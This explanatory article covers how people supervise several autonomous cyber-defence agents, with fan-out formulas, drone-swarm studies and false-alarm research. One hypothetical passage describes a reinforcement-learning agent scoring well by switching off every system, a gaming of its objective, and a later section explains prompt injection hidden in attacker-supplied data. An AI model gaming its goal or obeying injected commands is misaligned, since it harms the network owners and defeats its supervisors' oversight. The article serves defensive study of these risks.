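# Human oversight of multiple autonomous cyber systems

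## What does it mean to supervise several autonomous cyber systems?

Human oversight of autonomous cyber systems means directing and correcting software that defends computer networks on its own. An autonomous cyber agent is a program that observes a network, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. An action such as cutting a computer off the network or locking an account is called an automated response. An organisation may run several agents at once and make one person, the supervisor, responsible for directing them all and correcting their mistakes.

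Most of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), where a team monitors and responds to an organisation's security alerts. An alert is a detection system's warning of a possible attack. Many alerts are false alarms set off by harmless activity. AI is quickly becoming central to the work of these centres, though Kelly (2026) reported in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that trust in it is still lacking.

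### One intrusion from start to finish

In March 2023 criminals broke into Capita, a British outsourcing company that runs pension schemes for hundreds of organisations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined the company £14 million and published a timeline of the attack in its *Penalty Notice* (2025).

At 07:52 on 22 March an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, most likely from a website that installed it without the visitor noticing. The attacker then brought in Qakbot, which steals passwords and helps install other malicious software, and Cobalt Strike, which gives an outsider remote control of a machine.

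Capita's monitoring software took eight minutes to raise an alert, which it did at 08:00 with the second-highest priority. The alert was in plain English, identified the computer and pointed the analyst to a written procedure. Capita told the ICO, the regulator, that the software also stopped the suspect process at once. The ICO noted that Capita had not mentioned this in earlier answers, and that the process had still run long enough to let both programs in.

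Someone in the SOC then had to judge whether the alert was real and choose what to do. Capita's target for an alert of this priority was one hour. The centre often had only one analyst on shift, and since November 2022 it had met the target for fewer than 30% of such alerts. At 12:21, while the alert was still waiting for review, the attacker logged in with a domain administrator account, which gives wide control over the computers on a network.

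Staff responded at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert. They quarantined the computer, ran a virus scan and changed the user's password. By then the attacker had a foothold elsewhere, and spent the following days moving from machine to machine. On the evening of 29 March the attacker began copying data out of the network, nearly a terabyte in all, including records on more than 6.6 million people. In the early hours of 31 March the attacker launched ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner cannot use them, and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

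The ICO concluded that a quarantine within the first four hours would probably have confined the attack to one computer. This conclusion is counterfactual, but it fits the time the attacker needed to reach the administrator account. Capita's detection was automatic and quick, but its software could not isolate the computer automatically, so the attack continued until a person acted.

### What an agent observes and what it can do

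Autonomous cyber agents are supposed to close that gap. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes such an agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher". According to Kott, most existing tools take small actions, such as blocking a suspicious connection or removing a known virus, but do little to plan a multi-step response or repair a system after a successful attack.

Kott describes how an agent gets from alert to action, using a design that grew out of a NATO research project. The agent first collects data about its surroundings and itself, then compares the data with patterns in its memory. If the pattern looks like a compromise, a planning component proposes one or more responses. A selector checks these against the agent's goals and the network's technical limits, and removes steps that do not fit. If the agent cannot reach a conclusion alone, it may exchange information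 with other agents or a central command. It then carries out the plan, checking whether each step finished and whether it had the intended effect. Finally, the agent uses the gap between goal and result to improve its later choices. Kott adds that when time is short, the agent may have to skip deliberation and use simple "if this, do that" rules.

An agent that could observe every piece of data on a network and change every setting on every machine would have to handle an impractical number of observations and actions. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ten computers, each with ten programs, each with ten security settings. That allows 1,000 possible actions, compared with at most 361 legal moves per turn in the board game Go. Researchers have therefore worked with much simpler networks. One public competition used thirteen computers and gave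 the agent 62 observations (roughly, which machines looked clean and which infected). The agent had 158 actions for monitoring the network, cleaning an infected computer or setting up a decoy to mislead the attacker. The winning entry considered only 36 of them.

This arithmetic is one reason a supervisor is likely to oversee several agents rather than one. Lohn and colleagues think a single model that sees and does everything may be impossibly large, and they sketch an alternative in which many small agents each take a narrow job and pass information along. One agent might watch the programs and users on a computer, stop a process or lock someone out, and report whether the machine was infected. Another might receive only that report and use it to decide whether to isolate the machine. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a later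 competition that took up this idea, in which five agents each defend their own part of a network.

In 2023 Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use, but that is no longer true, at least for narrow jobs. In July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber released an agent designed to contain threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own when its confidence is high, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). The launch notice is good evidence that customers can buy such an agent, but it doesn't show how well the agent works.

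### Fixed rules, trial and error, and language models

The simplest agents follow fixed rules. Security teams write a "playbook" that ties an event to an action, and the software applies it whenever the event occurs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government security agency, gives the example of isolating the source of an event from the rest of the network, and advises using such actions to complement human responders, not replace them. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on strengthening networks by replaying attacks against emulated copies of them, puts scripted agents at the bottom of a scale of adaptability because they don't reason while they run. (One step up are planning agents, which assemble their own sequence of actions from a model of the network.) A supervisor can read a playbook beforehand and know what the software will do, but the software may fail to respond to an attack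 that no one wrote a rule for.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of following written rules. Developers let it try actions in a simulated network, where one program awards points for good results and another adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how the score is defined. Lohn and colleagues point out that if the goal is only to keep malicious software off all systems, an agent can meet it by switching them all off. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) judge these agents strong at quick tactical choices, such as which firewall rule to change under time pressure, but weak on networks that differ from those used in training. The number of things an agent can observe and do is usually fixed before training, so a network of a different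 size or layout requires retraining. What the agent has learned is stored as numerical weights, which a supervisor cannot read like a playbook.

Agents based on language models start with broad knowledge from their training text. Such an agent can read an alert, relate it to what it knows about similar attacks, draft a firewall rule and explain the choice in plain language. According to *COHORT*, this helps with the two problems with reinforcement learning, opacity and poor transfer to new networks. But language models also take in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, which creates a new line of attack. An attacker can hide a command in material that the agent is only supposed to examine. Dotterrer and colleagues call this attack, known as prompt injection, the foremost unsolved problem in the security of advanced models. They cite work by Nasr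 and colleagues, who bypassed twelve recently published defences in 2025 with success rates above 90%. Prompt injection is a particular problem for defensive agents because much of what they have to examine comes from attackers.

### Four places for a person

Engineers use the word "loop" for a system's repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and they describe human control by where the person stands in relation to that loop. Paul Phister of the US Air Force Research Laboratory distinguished four positions in a 2012 conference paper, *Humans and Their Impact on Cyber Agility*. The timescales in the table come from that paper; the descriptions follow current usage.

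| Position | What the person does | Phister's timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | Sets rules and limits in advance; the system acts within them | Days to months |
| In the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Milliseconds to seconds |
| On the loop | Watches while the system acts, and can step in | Minutes to hours |
| After the loop | Reviews actions once the system has taken them, and reverses the bad ones | Minutes to hours |

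Phister's millisecond entry for "in the loop" refers to the pace of events that a person in that position would have to match. People cannot approve actions that quickly, and this mismatch is his main reason for wanting them out of that position. He offered all four timescales as a framework, without measurements to support them.

Phister also uses "on the loop" in an unusual sense. In his version, the system runs by itself until it reaches a set decision point, waits for the person to decide, and then runs on to the next one, whereas in the usual version it does not wait. The difference matters most when the supervisor is busy elsewhere. A system that needs approval does nothing until the supervisor returns, so an attacker can continue, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead even if it is wrong.

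An organisation can choose different positions for different cases. Phister thought a combination would work best, with the mix depending on the mission. Lohn and colleagues suggest that an agent's freedom should depend on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. They also observe that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without further approval, so an agent that had to ask first would be under similar limits, though it would lose its speed advantage if it had to ask at every step.

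### An example company

A hypothetical company has 2,000 computers, four defensive agents and one supervisor on shift. The first agent sets aside alerts it classes as false alarms and ranks the rest. The second isolates computers by disconnecting them from the network. The third locks accounts whose activity suggests a stolen password. The fourth installs patches, which are updates that fix known software weaknesses, and restarts computers when a patch requires it.

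Suppose the Capita file arrives here at 07:52. The alert follows at 08:00, and the sorting agent ranks it near the top. Before the supervisor has finished reading the alert, the isolation agent disconnects the laptop and the account agent locks out its user, who can no longer work. If the attack is real, the company has contained it. If it is a false alarm, the supervisor has to work out that two agents acted on the ranking of a third, then undo both actions. The same mistake on the computer that runs the payroll would be much more disruptive.

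The company could position its supervisor differently for each agent. It might let the sorting agent work alone and have the supervisor check a sample of its discarded alerts at the end of the day, after the loop. The supervisor could watch the isolation agent's actions on ordinary laptops and reverse them when necessary, but the agent would need the supervisor's approval before isolating the payroll server. Patching could run within limits that staff had set weeks earlier, such as no restarts during office hours. One person would then have four kinds of duty towards four programs during the same shift.

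Lohn and colleagues used interviews with 23 experts and a literature review to draw up requirements for trustworthy systems, including several about what the supervisor needs from the software. Operators must get enough current information to know what is going on, be able to redirect or stop the system, and have a log of what each agent did and why. The example company's supervisor would then work much like an air traffic controller. Kott expects more distant supervision, closer to that of a manager who reviews the staff's work and rewrites their instructions. He thinks it unwise to intervene directly in an agent's fast work, and would have the supervisor watch its behaviour over time and change its goals or constraints while it runs.

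The literature on such arrangements contains two disputes that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a person can keep up with many agents, a question of attention, workload and understanding that experiments can partly settle. The second is whether a person should have to keep up at all, given how fast attacks move, how people behave under pressure, and what happens when software makes a mistake with nobody watching. Answering one does not settle the other. The example company might find that its supervisor can cope with four agents and still let the isolation agent act alone, because even a prompt approval would come too late. Or it might find that the supervisor cannot cope, and hire a second one rather than let the agents act unsupervised.

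## How many agents can one person supervise?

Whether one supervisor can keep up with the example company's four agents depends mostly on how often each agent needs help and how long the help takes. Robotics researchers use these two quantities to calculate fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling below an acceptable level. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one operator controlled anywhere from one to twelve unmanned aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. Most of the measurements come from robots and drones, so they apply to cyber defence only by analogy.

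### The basic formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Suppose each of the company's agents runs well for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the supervisor's attention. Each agent goes through a 15-minute cycle and takes up 3 minutes of it, so the supervisor can attend to five agents in turn before the first one needs help again:

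fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = (12 + 3) / 3 = 5

This is a special case of an equation published in 2004 by two computer scientists at Brigham Young University. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divided activity time (AT) by interaction time, where activity time is how long a machine does useful work after receiving a command:

fan-out = AT / IT, where AT = (O × IT) + NT

O stands for overlap, the share of the interaction time during which the machine keeps working. A car is nearly always moving while its driver steers, so its overlap is close to 1. Its neglect time is tiny, so its activity time is barely longer than its interaction time, and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does nothing during setup, so its overlap is 0, but it may then run for months, and one person can look after many.

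The familiar formula holds only when overlap is 1. If the company's agents stop work while the supervisor corrects them, overlap is 0 and the equation gives 12 / 3 = 4. The supervisor still supervises five agents, but at any moment one is stopped for correction and four are working.

Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts: checking all the machines and choosing which to help, recalling what that machine was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. They found that giving the command was a minor part of the work when people controlled several robots. Checking and recalling take longer as the number of machines grows, so an interaction time measured with two agents will probably be an underestimate for ten.

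To test the equation, Olsen and Wood had people guide simulated robots through a maze in search of targets. The simplest robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, a second type bounced off and kept going, and the most capable planned a route around nearby obstacles. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could handle, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots working at a time.

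| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 |

With the same controls, fan-out ranged from less than 2 to about 9 depending on the robot and the maze. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll reduced fan-out for the planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, their fan-out dropped from 2.54 to 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one robot going all the time. This result is a concern for cyber agents, whose main appeal is speed.

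Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, because most of it happens in a person's head. They calculated it from the other two quantities and checked whether it stayed the same for robots with identical controls. It did in the first two competitions, within statistical error. With the smaller screen, interaction time was noticeably higher for the simplest robots than for the others, so the equation is only an approximation.

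The figures in the table also come from people competing for cash prizes. In earlier sessions, some participants were paid but did not try very hard, and their fan-out was lower, although videotapes showed they could have done better. A supervisor near the end of a quiet night shift may be more like those participants than like the people competing for prizes.

### Waiting for attention

The basic formula leaves out two delays. Several agents may need help at once, and the supervisor may not notice that an agent needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell added both as wait time (WT):

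fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With no waiting, this reduces to the basic formula. If waiting adds 3 minutes to each interaction at the example company, fan-out falls from 5 to 3 (12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3).

Wait time covers the time an agent spends queued while the supervisor helps another, and the time it goes without help because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed the problem. Once the supervisor turns to the agent, the time spent working out what is happening counts as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that this reorientation took significant time, but their software tracked mouse clicks and could not separate it from the rest of the interaction.

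The researchers measured the delays with 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. The software offered one of four levels of help, from a plain table of times to automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it. The average wait in a queue was 35 seconds, while the average wait for someone to notice a problem was 264 seconds. The researchers counted the second delay only when the person was not busy with another task. The longest delays therefore came from people failing to notice a drone in trouble, not from having too many known problems to deal with.

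Adding the measured waits to the formula cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software version. People did badly with one version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak evidence.

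Using such figures is circular, because waiting time itself depends on the number of agents. Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting time with four drones, and a person with two would presumably have had shorter waits. The example company's fan-out of 3 is right only if agents still wait 3 minutes when there are three of them. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit on how many machines a person can control, not an exact prediction.

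A separate calculation also gives a limit of three agents. With a fan-out of 5, the supervisor has no spare time, because five agents at 3 minutes each fill the 15-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep the company's supervisor busy for 12 of every 15 minutes, or 80% of the time, and three would keep them busy for 60%. On these numbers, which are invented but not unreasonable, the company already has one agent too many.

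### Two experiments with cyber agents

Mancuso, Funke and colleagues (2015) tested how many cyber agents one person can supervise in *Capturing Performance in Cyber Human Supervisory Control*, and knew of no earlier experiment on the question. They used a simulation called BOARD 1.5 to vary the number of autonomous agents available to a person, and expected performance and thinking to change as the number grew. But people's span of control, roughly the number of agents they actually directed, did not change when more were available.

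This null result has several possible explanations. People may have reached their limit with the smallest number of agents and ignored any extra ones. Olsen and Wood relied on this behaviour when they gave each racer 18 robots and counted how many were moving. The task may also have needed only a few agents, so the others had nothing useful to do. Olsen and Wood also met this problem, which they called task saturation. Crowding kept fan-out low when all their robots started in one corner of the maze, so Olsen and Wood spread them around the edge to get a fair measurement. Finally, span of control may have changed by too little for the experiment to detect.

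A null result can rule out a large effect if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect one, but it can't show that a person can supervise any number of agents or that extra agents do no harm. To distinguish a limit in the person from a limit in the task, researchers would need to vary the workload as well as the number of agents, and measure how well the network held up.

The explanation matters more in cyber defence than in a maze, where a simple robot that nobody attends to runs into an obstacle and stops. If the example company bought four more agents and its supervisor went on directing three, the other five could keep isolating computers and locking accounts with nobody watching.

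The same team also compared fan-out estimates with people's performance in a cyber task. Mancuso, Funke and colleagues (2015), in *Human Span-Of-Control in Cyber Operations*, argued that fan-out describes only the task and its environment. They regarded it as an upper bound on what a person can do because it leaves out how people think, their workload and how often they are interrupted.

### How long the supervisor dares to look away

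Later work with robots traced part of the overestimate to the concept of neglect time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the term mixes how long a machine can manage by itself with how long the person thinks it can. The machine's ability sets the upper bound, which the paper calls potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the person's estimate moves away from the machine's real ability.

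The basic formula can illustrate the effect of trust. Suppose the isolation agent can work alone for 12 minutes, but its supervisor has seen it make a bad mistake and now checks it after 6. If each visit takes 3 minutes, the supervisor has time for three such agents instead of five. A supervisor who trusts the agents too much and leaves each one for 20 minutes seems to have time for seven, but each agent then spends 8 minutes of every cycle working below the acceptable level.

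Perkins and colleagues ran a study to validate their model. They found that the two most common older formulas both overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted, and that the new model was more accurate. A second study, described in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a new test environment with more uncertainty.

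Olsen and Wood had seen the same behaviour two decades earlier. They first measured neglect time by placing robots at random and timing them until they stopped. The results were much too high because people intervened earlier than that. Videotapes showed them steering robots away from dead ends long before the robots got there, and setting short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems alone.

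In a doctoral dissertation covering three experiments, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concludes that the number of agents one person can supervise depends on how well the person's attention matches what the agents can do, not just on the agents' autonomy. If this holds for cyber agents, a better agent will not free the supervisor's time until the supervisor has learned to leave it alone. Learning this may be slow, because seeing only a log of completed actions gives a supervisor less evidence of an agent's ability than watching a robot cross a maze.

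### One commander and a hundred robots

A military field exercise suggests that the number could be much higher. In November 2021 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final exercise of its OFFSET programme in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. A commander in a virtual reality headset directed a swarm of ground robots and small drones, which searched the town for intelligence, hostile forces and a high-value target. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 80 to 95 physical vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

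Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a program calculated a workload score from these readings every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%, though the paper reports 3.2%) reached that level.

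Other people have struggled with far fewer machines. McGuire and Monarrez (2021) report in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* that five of six operators violated airspace when they managed more than one ScanEagle, a military surveillance drone.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the OFFSET commanders gave orders. A commander could order a survey of a building without choosing the vehicles. A central program picked suitable ones nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes and tried to get around obstacles. Drones that finished their task flew home by themselves. The team also wrote mission plans in advance and tested them in simulation, so the commander could start a whole phase with one signal. One shift's plan used eight such orders to launch all 91 physical vehicles. In terms of fan-out, the commander was supervising something closer to eight groups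 than 91 separate robots, and the team had made many of the decisions beforehand.

The commander also had help from people in the field, who watched for safety and changed drone batteries. One of them walked through the launch area with a device that reactivated drones disabled by the exercise's simulated enemies.

Group commands save attention by hiding detail, but the commanders had trouble when they needed that detail. On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the team launched all the vehicles at once and tried to keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, 70 of the commander's 432 workload scores (16.2%) were in overload. Workload peaked at times while the commander was preparing new orders. It was highest when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked above the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their task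 or were out of action.

The longest period of overload in that shift, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came after most of the visitors had left. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. These questions would be simple with a handful of robots, but they were hard to answer from a display organised around groups.

Perkins found the same trade-off in experiments. People need group commands to supervise large numbers of agents, but these commands reduce their ability to see and direct individual agents. Perkins's model can estimate the size of that reduction. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, by Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, contrasts managing robots one at a time with managing the team through prepared plays, which let the operator ignore some of the information about each robot.

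In the example company, a supervisor might order the agents to isolate every computer that had opened a certain attachment. The screen could then show that 214 computers were isolated without making it obvious that one of them runs the payroll.

Adams and colleagues show that one trained person can direct real missions with a very large swarm. This does not establish a fan-out of 100, mainly because fan-out depends on how many machines are doing acceptable work, while a workload score measures how hard the commander is working. Many of the vehicles were blocked or out of action during the missions, sometimes while the commander's score was normal. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the score was an average from an existing model, although the job was highly visual. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years.

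### What carries over to cyber defence

The amount of attention a person has to give is likely to matter as much in a security operations centre as it does with robots. The number of agents is a less useful measure, because a company can copy a software agent at almost no cost. It could run four agents for the whole network or one on each of its 2,000 computers, and the supervisor's workload would depend on how many decisions reached a person. If each decision takes 3 minutes and the example company's supervisor is busy at most 70% of the time, the supervisor can make 14 decisions an hour. Four agents that each need help every 15 minutes would need 16 decisions an hour. The workload would be about the same if those 16 requests came from 400 agents, apart from the extra time needed to keep track of more agents.

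Two thousand copies of the same program also share the same weaknesses, so one faulty rule could make all of them need help within minutes. But the supervisor may be able to correct every copy by changing that rule once. The OFFSET team had no such single fix for drained batteries, which people had to replace by hand.

The fan-out formulas are also built for similar machines working independently, but the company's agents differ and depend on one another. The differences are fairly easy to handle by adding up the share of the supervisor's time each agent takes. If the sorting agent takes 10%, the isolation agent 30%, the account agent 25% and the patching agent 5%, the total is 70% and the supervisor is at the limit. Dependence is harder to handle because one wrong ranking by the sorting agent can leave the supervisor with two other agents' actions to undo. *Enabling Human Interaction with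 Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes tasks in which robots must coordinate closely and a person manages the coordination. In such tasks, the burden on the person grows faster than the number of robots.

The OFFSET commanders also had a three-dimensional model of the town, with each group of vehicles in its own colour and an icon showing each vehicle's battery level and current task. They could at least spot a robot that had stopped moving. Computer networks have diagrams too, but distance on a diagram is little guide to danger, because an attacker who has an administrator's password, as the one at Capita did, may be able to reach almost any machine in a single step.

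Many of an agent's mistakes give no visible sign. The sorting agent looks the same when it discards a genuine alert as when it is working well. If the supervisor takes an hour on average to notice a mistake, and the neglect and interaction times stay the same, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives 12 / (3 + 60) + 1, or about 1.2. The supervisor could therefore handle only about one agent, even though they would have nothing to do for most of the hour.

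The largest difference is that a human attacker can influence when the agents need help, for example by striking at night or setting off several problems at once. Fan-out is an average, and it works best when problems arrive at scattered times, as they do when robots run into obstacles. OFFSET included simulated enemies that put vehicles out of action, but these were markers and devices placed around the town, and they could not respond to how busy the commander was.

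If all four of the example company's agents need help at the same moment, one gets it immediately and the others wait 3, 6 and 9 minutes. The average wait is 4.5 minutes, which reduces fan-out to 2.6. The longest wait will matter more to an attacker, because for those nine minutes the last agent either does nothing or acts unchecked, depending on whether it needs approval.

An attacker could also create false calls for help to keep the supervisor busy. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues note in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the standard formula ignores false alarms and assumes a person who moves from one robot to the next in an orderly way. If every genuine problem came with a false one that also took 3 minutes to handle, interaction time would double to 6 minutes and fan-out would fall from 5 to 3, even with no queue.

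A company that staffs for the average will therefore be short of people during an attack. It could keep a second supervisor on call, who in the four-agent case would cut the longest wait from nine minutes to three. The two supervisors may also benefit from working together. In an experiment with robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*) found signs that operators who coordinate have spare capacity that they don't use when working alone. But the second supervisor has to understand the situation before helping, and that time counts as interaction time too.

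## What does information overload do to the people watching?

In the calculations so far, a call for help usually meant that an agent had a real problem. Alerts are less reliable. Most are false alarms even when the detector is accurate, because attacks are much rarer than ordinary activity.

### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

Suppose the example company's detection system checks 10,000 events a day, such as logins and downloads, and 10 of them are hostile. The system flags 90% of hostile events and only 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 attacks, misses 1, and raises about 100 false alarms from the other 9,990 events. Only about 8% of the 109 alerts are real. If each alert takes 10 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 18 hours, including more than 16 hours on false alarms.

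The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of events that are hostile, d is the share of hostile events that the system flags, and f is the share of harmless events that it flags. People who judge a detector by d and f alone, forgetting how small p is, commit the base-rate fallacy.

Even if the system caught all 10 attacks, the share of real alerts would only rise from 8% to 9%. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate f from 1% to about 0.09%, or 9 false alarms a day. Even with one supervisor on duty around the clock, 18 hours of alerts would fill 76% of the day. That is above the 70% at which performance tends to drop, and it doesn't include any time spent helping the four agents.

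Real networks can be far noisier. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115 million alerts that the security operations centre of a US supercomputing facility received between 2018 and 2022. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Spending 10 minutes on each alert would take 500 people working eight-hour shifts, even at the lower figure. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to the 11 successful attacks in that period.

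These alerts came from a single network monitoring tool, so the centre's total was higher. The centre also leaves parts of its network open to outside researchers, so it does not represent ordinary companies well.

Real alerts also come in bunches, which the simple calculation ignores. In November 2021 an attacker got into one of the facility's servers through a misconfigured database, then used the server to attempt 1,069 logins on other machines. The monitoring tool raised an alert for each attempt. But the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks, so even a team that cleared its entire queue every day would have missed them.

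### Correct but harmless

Analysts often call an alert "false" when the detector has worked correctly. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres for *99% False Positives*. The title comes from a lead analyst's estimate of how many of their centre's alerts were false. When the researchers asked what people meant by "false", they found that most such alerts were "benign triggers", in which the software had correctly matched a rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation.

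One interviewee described a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, a widely used software platform. The rule works, but many companies run old versions on purpose because other programs depend on them, so it produces many alerts that nobody will act on. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

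At the supercomputing facility, Yang and colleagues classed 49% of alerts as benign triggers. At least another 27% came from real attacks that had failed.

The distinction may explain why two studies differ on false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, in which staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. But when Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and only 2 disagreed. People who count only the detector's errors will give a much lower figure than people who count every alert that wasted their time.

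The remedies also differ. An engineer can rewrite a faulty rule, but recognising a benign trigger takes someone who knows what is normal in that organisation. One analyst described investigating a surge of unusual traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. The networking team, who sat at the next desks, hadn't known about it either. Defensive agents could add to this problem, since a detector with no record of the plan might flag a patching agent that restarts 200 computers overnight as an attack.

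### The Cry Wolf experiment

In 2019 researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington tested how false alarms affect people's judgement. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) describe the test software and the 73 alerts they wrote for it. Each alert reported logins to the same account from two cities, with too little or barely enough time between them for anyone to have made the trip. The cause might be a stolen password, but it might also be a phone that connects through its home country or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

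Each participant used a written guide to judge 50 of these alerts and decide which to escalate to a senior analyst. Half the alerts were false for 25 people, and 86% (43 of the 50) were false for another 26. Nobody knew the rate in advance or found out whether their answers were right. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gives the results, shown here as medians.

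| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alerts that people escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were genuine (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision is the base-rate effect again. People in the 50% group escalated 83% of genuine alerts and, judging by their precision, about 21% of false ones. Someone with the same skill, facing 7 genuine alerts and 43 false ones, would escalate about 6 genuine and 9 false, giving a precision of about 40%, close to what the second group achieved. The share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups, so there is little sign that the extra false alarms made anyone's judgement worse. They still created more work for the senior analyst, who would have had to examine two false alarms for every real one.

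The second group also took 40% longer, which would matter a great deal in a busy centre. But the groups may have differed from the start. Roden (2019) explains in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, the master's thesis behind the experiment, that a mix-up put a whole class of 20 students in the 50% group. Most of those who had volunteered outside class were in the other group. These volunteers averaged 23.6 minutes, compared with 16.7 for all participants, so some of the delay may be due to differences between the participants rather than what they were shown.

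Roden's thesis also gives the higher rate as 96%, with only 2 genuine alerts out of 50, and reports that people in that group were better at spotting them (98% on average, compared with 84%). The group sizes and average times match those in the 2023 paper, so the researchers probably relabelled some alerts as genuine between the thesis and the paper. The advantage disappeared with the new labels, so the detection result depends on how the researchers classified a handful of alerts.

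Roden classified only 2 of the 52 people recruited as having a background in cyber security, and everyone worked for less than an hour. The experiment can't show how months of false alarms affect a professional.

### Forty minutes of watching

Sustained attention is a separate problem from judging individual alerts. In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues asked 24 people to watch a scrolling display of network addresses for 40 minutes. Each update added a new line at the top, and participants had to press the space bar within three seconds if an address and port number in it matched an earlier entry in the same column. They varied how fast the display moved and how often a match appeared, with six people in each condition.

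| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | Detected, first 10 minutes | Detected, last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 80% |
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 75% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 44% |

Across all conditions, detection stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then fell to 69%. People also did worse when the display updated faster and when matches were rarer. Rarer matches seemed to hurt performance mostly at the faster speed, though this interaction fell just short of statistical significance. In pilot tests, people could not do the task effectively at 24 or more updates a minute.

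Some of these percentages are based on very few matches. In the slow condition with rare matches, six people each had four matches to find in every 10-minute period, so the drop from 88% to 75% is only three extra misses. The overall decline is better supported, and an earlier study by McIntire and colleagues found a similar one in a simulated cyber task.

The task itself is less like the work in a modern security operations centre. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that software could have found the matches, but defend the task as a model of new attacks that no rule yet covers. Analysts also usually set their own pace and move between different kinds of work, which may help them stay alert. The 30-minute shifts the researchers suggest are reasonable for someone watching a live feed, but the study doesn't show that every analyst needs a break after half an hour.

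Even the "rare" condition's rate of 1 in 20 was far higher than the rate at the supercomputing facility, where about 1 alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. In the Cry Wolf experiment, the group that saw more false alarms still had 7 genuine alerts in 50. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites an email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious messages as the messages became rarer. The paper suggests that detection may suffer only when nearly all alerts are false. If so, most laboratory tests have used conditions in which people still do fairly well.

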